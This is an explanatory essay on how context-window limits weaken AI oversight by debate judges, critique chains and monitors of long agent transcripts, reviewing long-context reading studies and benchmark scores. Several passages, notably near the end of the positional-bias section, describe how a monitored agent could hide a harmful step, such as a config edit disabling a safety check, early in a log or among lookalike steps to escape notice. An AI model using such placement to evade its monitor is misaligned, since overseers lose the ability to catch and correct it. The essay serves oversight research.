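# How context length limits affect AI oversight through debate, critique and transcript review

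## What overseers read and how their errors are counted

AI oversight means checking what an AI system writes or does, so that people can correct it, stop it or decline to rely on it. A person can check a short answer directly, but some output is too long or too specialised for that. Researchers have therefore proposed methods, known as scalable oversight, in which other AI systems do part of the checking. Most of these methods end with a person or an AI system reading a long text and giving a verdict. The text may be a debate between two models, a series of criticisms and replies, or the full log of an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools). The reader is often a language model, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to use long texts less well than short ones. An overseer that catches nearly everything in a short test may therefore miss problems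 in real use. Researchers disagree about how serious this is and whether better models will fix it.

### Tokens, windows and attention

Language models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make up 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the count includes the standing instructions, all earlier messages, tool definitions, tool results and the answer the model is writing, along with any reasoning it does first. Earlier messages and replies stay in by default, so the input grows with each exchange. Context capacity is the amount of input a model can use reliably, which may be less than its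 window. A developer can publish the size of the window, but capacity depends on the task and has to be measured.

A model draws on earlier text using attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which set how much information it takes from each earlier token. With query $q$, keys $k_j$ and lists of length $d$, the weight on token $j$ is $\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the tokens. Because the total is fixed, adding tokens leaves less weight for each of the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, and the others tie. Among 1,000 others it gets about 96% of the weight, and among a million it gets about 2%. This suggests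 why reading a million tokens is harder than reading a thousand, even when both fit in the context window. It doesn't prove that a model must fail on long inputs, because real models run many such comparisons in parallel across many layers, and training can sharpen the scores.

### Debate before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea on questions about science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters see the full story. Each is assigned an answer to defend, and one of the two answers is wrong. In each of three rounds, the debaters see the arguments so far and write their next ones simultaneously. The judge, a person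 or a model, then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The debaters may quote from the story. Software marks each quote as verified if it matches the text, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. For comparison, the experimenters ran consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer (the wrong one half the time) while the judge asks it questions. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

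A debate transcript grows by one argument per debater per round. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words an argument and consultants to 300, which kept transcripts in both formats to at most 900 words. They had found that model judges favour longer arguments, even worse ones, and did not want length to decide the result. If a judge also has to consult the source, its length adds to the transcript's. Khan and colleagues spared the judge a lot of reading by hiding the story, which *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by contrast, the debaters have no privileged access to the correct answers. Their advantage is supposed to come from general ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing before judges who range from non-expert people to small open models.

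### A chain of critiques and replies

A critique chain starts from a piece of work instead of a pair of rival answers. One model produces the work, and a second points out a flaw. The first model (or a third) replies, the critic may answer the reply, and a judge rules on whether the flaw is real. The hope is that finding a flaw is easier than producing flawless work. But a critique can be wrong or misleading, and a judge who cannot tell whether it is may need a critique of the critique.

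*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debates of three lengths. The judge reads one turn from the first model (A), that turn plus a second model's reply (AB), or both of these plus the first model's answer to the reply (ABA). The judge's verdict is then used as the reward in training. Reward hacking means that a model learns to please the judge without getting better at the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise compares opening statements alone with a full exchange. Its hypothesis is that a critic helps when it can tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the judge can alone. That seems like the right thing to check before adding another round.

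A straight chain adds one text per step, and each new participant has to read everything before it. The reading grows faster when the chain branches. If a piece of work draws three objections, each objection draws three replies and each reply draws three more, there are 39 texts to read on top of the original. In Irving's original protocol, the judge avoids this by ruling on only one small component of the dispute, and the result settles the whole. Khan and colleagues dropped that restriction in their experiments and had judges read the full transcript.

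### A monitor's review of an agent transcript

An agent receives a task, writes a message or a tool call (such as a command to run), gets a result, and continues this way until it finishes. Software records all of this in a transcript. Another model, the monitor, then receives a prompt containing the transcript, a description of the kinds of harmful or unauthorized action to look for, and a request for a verdict. People can review the transcripts the monitor flags.

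Tool results usually swell the record fastest, since one command can return an entire file or thousands of lines of test output. Longer tasks add to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. (A subagent is a helper model that the main agent sets to work, and it leaves a record of its own.)

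The agent does not need to hold all this in its window. When a session nears the limit, compaction replaces the earlier parts with a summary so the agent can keep working. Anthropic says the earlier Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens", which is more than its window holds. The complete transcript can therefore be longer than the agent's window, in which case a monitor with a window of the same size cannot read it all at once.

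Checking during the task, instead of once at the end, multiplies the amount a monitor has to read. If an agent performs 500 actions of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads only the finished transcript reads 500,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole record after every action reads about 125 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, the first costs $4 and the second roughly $1,000, although the discount for text the service has recently processed would cut the second figure to something like $30.

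### How long the inputs are

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 500 pages. The stories in the 2024 debate experiment had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or 17 or 18 pages. The judge had to read 900 words, perhaps 1,100 to 1,500 tokens, or three or four pages. Coding-agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, or about 1,250 pages, which is more than 300 times what the debate judge had to read. Good results from the debate experiment are therefore weak evidence of how well overseers would judge transcripts that long.

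In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-Turbo a better debater by fine-tuning it (training it further on example debates). They had to use shorter magazine articles to stay within a context window of about 4,000 tokens, and they blamed this limit for the modest gain.

Leading models now accept about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to the inexpensive Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry for the version released in November 2026, gives the same numbers. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reports 1,048,576 tokens, shared by the input, the model's thinking and its answer. A transcript of 500,000 tokens therefore fits in any of these windows,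 but one twice as long may not. OpenAI also doubles the input price of a whole request once the request passes 272,000 tokens.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe a monitor's errors. Recall is the share of real problems it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither means much alone, because a monitor that flags every transcript has perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

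In a hypothetical example, a company reviews 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain a real problem. Its monitor has a false positive rate of 2%, and its recall is 90% on short transcripts but 60% on long ones.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 60% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real problems caught | 9 | 6 |
| Real problems missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms (2% of 990) | about 20 | about 20 |
| Total flags | about 29 | about 26 |
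| Transcripts judged correctly | 97.9% | 97.6% |

The monitor now misses four times as many problems, but the other figures barely change. The staff who handle its flags see 26 flags instead of 29, a difference that could easily be chance, and overall accuracy drops by a third of a percentage point. To discover this decline, a company would have to plant known problems in long transcripts and count how many the monitor finds, because watching the monitor at work would not reveal it.

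Researchers also use measures that are harder to inflate. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a study of safety monitors, uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through. In the example, it falls from 94% to 79%. Studies of critics and judges also report the Matthews correlation coefficient and macro-F1. The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is equivalent to guessing. Macro-F1 scores each class of answer on both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores. Plain accuracy is good enough for a debate with one right and one wrong answer, where a judge who guesses scores 50%.

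### Three ways for length to defeat an overseer

In the simplest case, the prompt is longer than the context window, so Anthropic's service returns an error and the model produces nothing. The operator can at least see this failure and knows to shorten or divide the text.

A monitor can also misread an input that fits in its context window. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, a phenomenon known as context rot. The monitor still returns a verdict as usual, and nothing in the verdict shows that the model overlooked part of the input.

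Finally, the text may lack the evidence that the overseer needs. *The Oversight Gap* makes this precise with a server that handles one customer's request while another customer's private data is present. The monitor sees only the request and the response. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of such records when a leak has occurred and $P_0$ the distribution when none has. No monitor that sees one record at a time can achieve a balanced accuracy above

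$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records. If leaks leave no mark on the record, TV is 0 and the best possible monitor does no better than a coin. If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 75%.

The formula helps separate errors caused by bad reading from errors caused by missing evidence. If a monitor scores 50% when the ceiling is 75%, a better reader of the same record could recover 25 points. The remaining 25 are out of reach for any reader of that record, however long its context window. Debate judges can also lack the evidence they need. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

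Working around one limit can create another. Summarizing a transcript makes it fit in the overseer's context window, but if the summary omits a crucial line, the overseer is missing evidence and has no way to know.

The problem can be viewed in four ways, depending on what one emphasizes. The first view is that models read long inputs unreliably, especially at some positions in the text, so short tests overstate every overseer's reliability. The second is that better long-context models will remove this weakness. The third is that a debate judge needs to read only a few bits, however long the dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a very broad class of problems, the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The fourth is that length matters less than whether the overseer has the right evidence and clear instructions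 about what to look for.

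## The view that long inputs make models unreliable readers

The evidence for this view comes mostly from reading tests unrelated to oversight. A model reads some text and answers a question about it, while the experimenter varies where the answer appears, how much other text surrounds it, or how closely that text resembles the answer. Accuracy often falls as the input grows, even when the input fits easily in the context window. If models get simple questions about Wikipedia passages wrong, a monitor seems unlikely to do better at finding one bad command in a 500,000-token log. The monitor's job is harder in at least one respect, because nobody can tell it in advance what the bad command is, or whether there is one.

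### Where the answer stands

The best-known result is from 2023. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search system had picked the other passages because they looked relevant, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting the right topic. The experimenters used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, and moved the answer passage to different places in the list. With 20 passages, three of the models got these percentages right:

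| Place of the answer passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

This is positional bias, meaning that how well a model uses a piece of information depends on where it appears in the input. The effect was large for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model scored 56.1% from memory, with no passages, and 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer. When that passage was tenth out of 20, the model scored lower than it had with no passages. These prompts averaged about 2,900 tokens, or seven pages. A version of the same model with a window four times as large got almost identical scores.

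Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which models had to look up one random code in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of the larger-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% when the code was in the worst position for that model. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. These models can only look back at earlier tokens, so when the request comes last, they can't use it while processing the list. Repeating the request hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer took more than matching a string.

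Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, looked for the cause inside a model. They reran the 20-passage test on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and averaged the attention weights on each passage. Passages near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. They then took the questions the model got wrong when the answer was in the middle, and checked which passage its reply most resembled. In 74% of cases, it was one of the ten passages that received the most attention.

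The researchers' attempted fix is better evidence than this correlation. They placed a dummy passage at each position, measured how much attention it received, and subtracted that from the attention on the real passage there, to remove the effect of position. When the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, the corrected attention ranked its passage in the top three for 68% of questions, up from 21%. Using the corrected attention to answer questions raised accuracy by as much as 15 points. So the model had picked up on the relevant passage, but its bias toward the start and end of the input outweighed this.

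### The shift towards late text

Later studies reached different conclusions about whether models read the middle of an input least reliably. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found a pattern that explains much of the disagreement. They tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured each input's length as a fraction of the model's window instead of in tokens. In each test they hid a few facts (Julie is younger than Julian, Samantha is younger than Julie) at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text.

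When the input filled up to about half the context window, the models did worst with facts in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy for facts at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for facts at the end held up, so the U-shaped pattern became one in which the models did better with later facts. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, had found a similar pattern at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with models generally favouring text near the end and often doing better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

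The halfway mark may not apply to windows of a million tokens, which are about eight times larger than any in the experiment. If it does, a monitor would be weakest on the middle of a 300,000-token transcript and on the opening of a 900,000-token one. The opening matters because it usually contains the user's request and the limits the user set. A monitor that has lost track of those can read a late command perfectly and still misjudge whether the agent had permission to run it.

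Veseli and colleagues also asked models two questions about each set of facts, one that the text answered outright (is Julie younger than Julian?) and one that required an inference (is Samantha younger than Julian?). When a model got the first question wrong, it got the second right only 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When it got the first right, it got the second right 72% to 82% of the time, and for some models the position of the facts then hardly mattered. Most of the positional bias in reasoning therefore came from failures to find the facts, although models still got 18% to 28% of the inferences wrong after finding the stated fact.

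### Length with nothing to distract the model

Adding text to a prompt gives a model more to search and more to be distracted by, and usually puts more distance between the evidence and the question. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into its evidence and its question, and inserted filler between them. The evidence was in one block at the very beginning, where it should be easy to find.

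In a separate run, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recite the evidence and the question word for word. It did so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems when the input also contained 30,000 tokens of essays, but its accuracy at answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The experimenters then removed the distraction in stages, first replacing the essays with blank spaces, which carry almost no information. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, the scores of Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still fell by at least 7 points on every task, and Llama's fell by 48 on a task that only required adding three numbers.

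The masking control goes further. Here the software blocks all attention to the filler, so the model attends to exactly the words it would see in the short prompt. The only difference is that the question now stands 30,000 positions further from the evidence. The losses at that length were these:

| Task | Llama, short prompt | Change | Mistral, short prompt | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding three listed variables | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
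| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Distance between the evidence and the question may explain part of the drop in accuracy, and Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models with a bias towards some positions over others. Distance can't explain all of it, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when they put all the whitespace before the evidence, which kept the evidence and the question side by side. "Length alone" may slightly overstate these results, since the masking test leaves the distance in place and the side-by-side test leaves the extra tokens in place. The distinction hardly matters for an overseer, because a long transcript has plenty of both.

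The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on the adding task, 1 point on multiple choice, 3.1 on code and 7 on mathematics. Gemini 2.0 lost less than 4 points on any task at that length, and gained 6.2 on mathematics. The paper also reports a 67.6-point drop for Claude on multiple choice, but its Claude figures are hard to trust because it prints identical numbers for two different tasks and names one version of Claude in the table and another in the text. The severe losses were mainly in two small open models, which would be poor choices today for overseeing a capable agent.

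If long inputs lower a model's accuracy, shortening them should raise it again, and it did. The experimenters had Mistral recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only that recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler in the original input, this raised its score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a different, more realistic test. The method depends on the model knowing which evidence to recite, which is easy for a maths problem but much harder for a log that may or may not record a crime.

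### Near misses and indirect wording

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, with filler more disruptive than whitespace. The usual test of long-context retrieval hides one sentence in a long document and asks for it in nearly the same words. Models do so well on this test that it has become a poor guide to how they perform on other tasks. Chroma made it harder by making the question less similar to the hidden sentence and by adding distractors, which are sentences that resemble the right one but don't answer the question.

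One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had got from a college classmate. The answer, in a hidden sentence, was to write every week. The distractors gave other advice from a college professor or a high school classmate, or the college classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a wrong one with confidence.

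Making the hidden sentence's wording less like the question's had a similar effect. Chroma wrote eight hidden sentences for each question, ranging from close to distant in wording. Strong models handled even the distant ones in short inputs, so the sentences were not too hard in themselves. As Chroma added irrelevant text, accuracy fell faster for the distant sentences than for the close ones.

Agent logs tend to have both of these features. Suppose a monitor is told to flag any attempt to disable a safety check. The log won't contain the words "disable a safety check", but it may contain a one-line configuration edit that disables one, among 200 harmless edits to similar files. A test that hides one clearly worded sentence in a pile of essays is very weak evidence of how well the monitor would find that edit.

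Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so a model doesn't have to read everything, and it stands to gain if customers believe long prompts work badly. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of its results, and Du and colleagues provide some. Chroma also published the code needed to repeat its tests.

### How attention thins out

Even harmless text can draw weight away from what matters, since attention weights share a fixed total. If one relevant token scores $m$ points above $n-1$ tied others, its weight is

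$$w = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}.$$

Every added token adds 1 to the denominator. That is tiny next to $e^m$, which is about 22,000 when $m$ is 10, but a long transcript has hundreds of thousands of tokens. The right-hand column below gives the lead the relevant token would need to keep the weight it had among 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens ($n$) | Weight when $m = 10$ | Lead needed to keep the weight at 0.96 |
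|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 800,000 | 0.03 | 16.7 |

Researchers call this attention dilution. To keep the relevant token's weight steady, its lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also derives this result. If there is a ceiling on the scores a model can produce, a long enough input will always outweigh the relevant token. But the required lead grows slowly, by only 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length.

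The example describes one attention head (one of the many parallel comparisons in each layer), and a real model could do better. In a real text, the distractors don't all have the same score. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that if the relevant token outscores its closest competitor by $m$, it gets at least the weight given by the formula, and more if the other tokens score lower still. Faint signals can also survive. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output, because a later step rescales it. The signal is lost only if the other tokens also add noise.

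Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this in a small model they trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000, or about a million tokens. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, and nearly all of it now came from the wrong documents.

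They multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, as the formula suggests, and this brought accuracy at 10,000 documents back to about 17%. Other systems did about as badly on the same collections. An ordinary search model, which scores each document separately and so has no shared attention to dilute, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash, with no special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Much of the decline at this scale therefore has causes other than attention. With 20 times as many documents, more of them look like the right answer, so any reader would make more mistakes.

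*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) applied the same kind of logarithmic scaling to a different model. At 64,000 tokens, the model's accuracy rose from 1% to 100% at finding one hidden item, from 0% to 83% at finding one among lookalikes, and from 0% to 21% on the harder task of following a chain of variables. The unscaled model had managed only 17% on that last task at 16,000 tokens, so the scaling prevented the loss that came with length but couldn't give the model a skill it lacked.

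Dilution also depends on the formula used to compute attention weights, which is usually softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies an alternative that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them need not reduce the relevant token's weight.

### Why the two ends have an advantage

The dilution formula treats every position alike, so it can't explain why the middle should suffer most. Two papers from 2026 trace the advantage of the ends to the basic design of the models. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, begins with a model that has had no training at all. In such a model each token takes a plain average of itself and everything before it. The first token goes into every one of these averages. In the next layer it goes in again, both directly and through all the tokens that have already absorbed it. After $H$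 layers of averaging, the influence of a token at position $x$ (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) on the final token is

$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With three layers, text 1% of the way into the input has about 44 times the influence of text halfway through. The final token has an advantage for a different reason. Each layer adds its result to a copy of the token's earlier state (a residual connection), so the final token's own content can reach the output without being averaged with other tokens. Text in the middle benefits much less from either effect.

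Chowdhury found the predicted U shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and of Qwen2, a small open model, and it persisted in Qwen2 after ordinary training. He measured influence rather than accuracy, and he states that he is not claiming the bias is insurmountable.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for trained models and adds the effect of positional encoding (the component that marks each token's position). Its predictions closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, show that the bias occurs even in short texts. In ten-word windows, four models relied more on recent words with each successive layer, and scrambling the words barely changed the pattern.

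An older explanation is that the bias comes from the training data. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that models rarely get practice with inputs in which the crucial detail could be anywhere. Its remedy was to train Mistral-7B on questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, scattered through inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This significantly reduced the model's tendency to miss information in the middle. The two explanations are compatible, since a model's design creates an initial bias that training can correct to varying degrees. This is also a reason to expect the bias to differ between models.

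### How much position matters in practice

The effect of a passage's position in the input differs between models and sometimes nearly disappears. In the 2023 test, Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points across positions, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's varied by 22. Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 depths and found no notable effect of position, although accuracy fell as inputs got longer. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a blind spot in the middle is the only problem.

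The most direct objection comes from Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from passages found by a search system.) They argue that the usual experiment exaggerates the effect of a passage's position because it surrounds one good passage with obviously useless ones. In their own version of that experiment, moving the good passage changed accuracy by up to 5 points. They then took passages returned by real search systems and compared several ways of ordering them, including one that put the passages most likely to help in the positions where the model uses them best. None did significantly better than a random order.

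Their explanation is that the favoured positions help misleading passages as well as good ones. For over 60% of questions, the top ten results from the stronger search systems included at least one highly misleading passage. Moving the top results to the favoured positions also increases the influence of the misleading ones, and the effects roughly cancel. In the controlled test, a misleading passage by itself lowered scores by about 6 points, somewhat more than position did.

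This is a fair criticism of the idea that position is a practical problem for search, but it has limited force for transcripts. The prompts contained five or ten short passages. A search system can also shuffle its results, whereas a monitor needs to see an agent's actions in their original sequence to understand them.

Newer models give mixed results. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in May 2026 by placing a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens. Newer models did clearly better than older ones when the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with the problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle, a loss of 88 points, while its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. The scores of the other three newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro,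 Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) differed by no more than 4 points between the two positions at 64,000 tokens.

However, when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the length. Some of this may be confusion about which problem to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the other problems, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully separate positional bias from this kind of interference. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to about 14 points.

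The experiment also changes the position of the task itself, which an operator can control for a monitor. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual scores. At 64,000 tokens, it fully reversed the loss in only two of the four older models that still had one. Repeating a monitor's instructions after the transcript is therefore an easy precaution, but the operator can't do the same for the evidence without already knowing where it is.

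An agent being monitored can partly control where evidence of its behavior appears in the transcript. It can take a harmful step early and follow it with hours of ordinary work, or surround it with harmless steps that look the same. A positional effect that averages out over random search results could still matter a great deal if the agent learns where a harmful step is least likely to be noticed.

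## The view that better long-context models will solve the problem

Many of the worst results in those reading tests come from models that nobody would now choose as a monitor, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B. A more hopeful interpretation is therefore that unreliable reading is a fault of particular models, which developers will fix. The best support for this view is the steep rise in scores on two tests, MRCR and GraphWalks, in 2026. Both use inputs of up to a million tokens, so they cover the transcript lengths that worry overseers.

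### How MRCR works

In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking an assistant for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a blog post about rocks. Some requests are identical. In the eight-needle version, the user asks for a poem about tapirs eight times, and the assistant writes a different one each time, with pieces on other subjects in between. At the end, the user asks for one of the poems by number, such as the sixth, and the model must reproduce it word for word.

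Searching for tapirs leaves eight poems to choose from, so the model also has to keep track of their order. If it found all eight and then guessed, it would pick the right one an eighth of the time. Software scores each answer by how closely its text matches the right poem, and the published figure is the average. A model can therefore score 96% without being right exactly 96% of the time, because a slightly garbled copy earns most of the credit and the wrong poem may earn a little.

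Scores depend heavily on the number of needles. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, notes that Google often cites a score of 91.5% at 128,000 tokens, which may come from an easier version of the test. In Google's technical report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores no more than 58% with eight needles at lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

### MRCR scores in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then, in September, GPT-6 Astra. The table combines the GPT-5.4 scores in *Long Context Benchmarks* with the later scores OpenAI published for the two longest ranges. All scores are percentages on the eight-needle version.

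| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3 | | |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0 | | |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3 | | |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

GPT-6 Astra does about as well on inputs of 512,000 tokens and more as GPT-5.4 did on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. On these longest inputs, scores went from 63 points below perfect to 26 below, and then to less than 4 below, in about six months.

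Anthropic's models had made a similar jump earlier. In *Long Context Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5% at a million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 76.0%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February, scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million, although Google had offered million-token windows for two years. The survey concluded in March that Opus 4.6 was the only model to stay above 70% at a million tokens. Both of OpenAI's later models have since passed 70%.

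Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because the companies run the test differently. The survey found scores of 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9% for GPT-5.2 on inputs of up to about 256,000 tokens. It attributes the spread to how much reasoning the testers allowed and how they averaged the results. Such differences are far too small to explain a rise from 36.6% to 96.3%. A short context window can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 looked nearly perfect on short inputs, but nobody could test it beyond 256,000 tokens, where its window ended. GPT-5.4, which has a longer window, scored within about 2 points of GPT-5.2 at every length they shared, but its scores fell sharply beyond that.

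The newest models are harder to compare. OpenAI's September results include no MRCR scores for rival models, and Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.2 cover 14 tests but not MRCR or GraphWalks.

### Following links with GraphWalks

Copying out a poem takes little reasoning once the model has found it. GraphWalks, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, requires some reasoning as well. Its prompt contains a long list of one-way links between points, called nodes, which together form a graph. The nodes are named with random letters and digits, so the model can't guess from the names which ones are linked.

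One kind of question asks for a node's parents, meaning all the nodes that link to it. Another asks for a breadth-first search (BFS), in which the model starts at one node and finds every node a given number of steps away. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. B and C are one step from A, and D and E are two steps away. The model can't look for B's links until it has found B, so missing an early link may make it miss everything beyond that link. If a model finds each link 95% of the time, it will reach the end of a single chain of four links only 81% of the time. The scoring penalizes both missing and wrong nodes.

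*Long Context Benchmarks* reports that at a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% on GraphWalks parents questions and about 40% on GraphWalks BFS questions, compared with 76.0% on MRCR. The scoring rules differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the two GraphWalks scores suggests that chains of dependent lookups were much harder for this model than a single round of lookups.

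BFS scores have also risen quickly. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a wiki page that copies results from Anthropic's system card (the developer's report on a model's tests), lists scores at a million tokens of 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Fable 5's score is about double that of Opus 4.6 four months earlier. But it still missed about a fifth of the credit on a task with exact rules, no misleading wording and nothing to interpret.

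### Where further gains could come from

Developers say little about what produced these gains. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra as a whole resulted from work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say which of these improved its reading of long inputs.

Training on long tasks is a likely cause of these gains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, software or another model scores the result, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If the task takes hours and the user's requirements appear only at the start, a model that loses track of them will tend to score badly. Training then favors using early text well, even if no one set out to teach that skill. Long tasks are now common in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes engineering tasks on which the strongest models often work for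 close to 20 hours. Companies sell agents that do this kind of work, so they would want to fix long-context failures even if nobody needed a better monitor. This seems to me the best argument for expecting the gains to continue.

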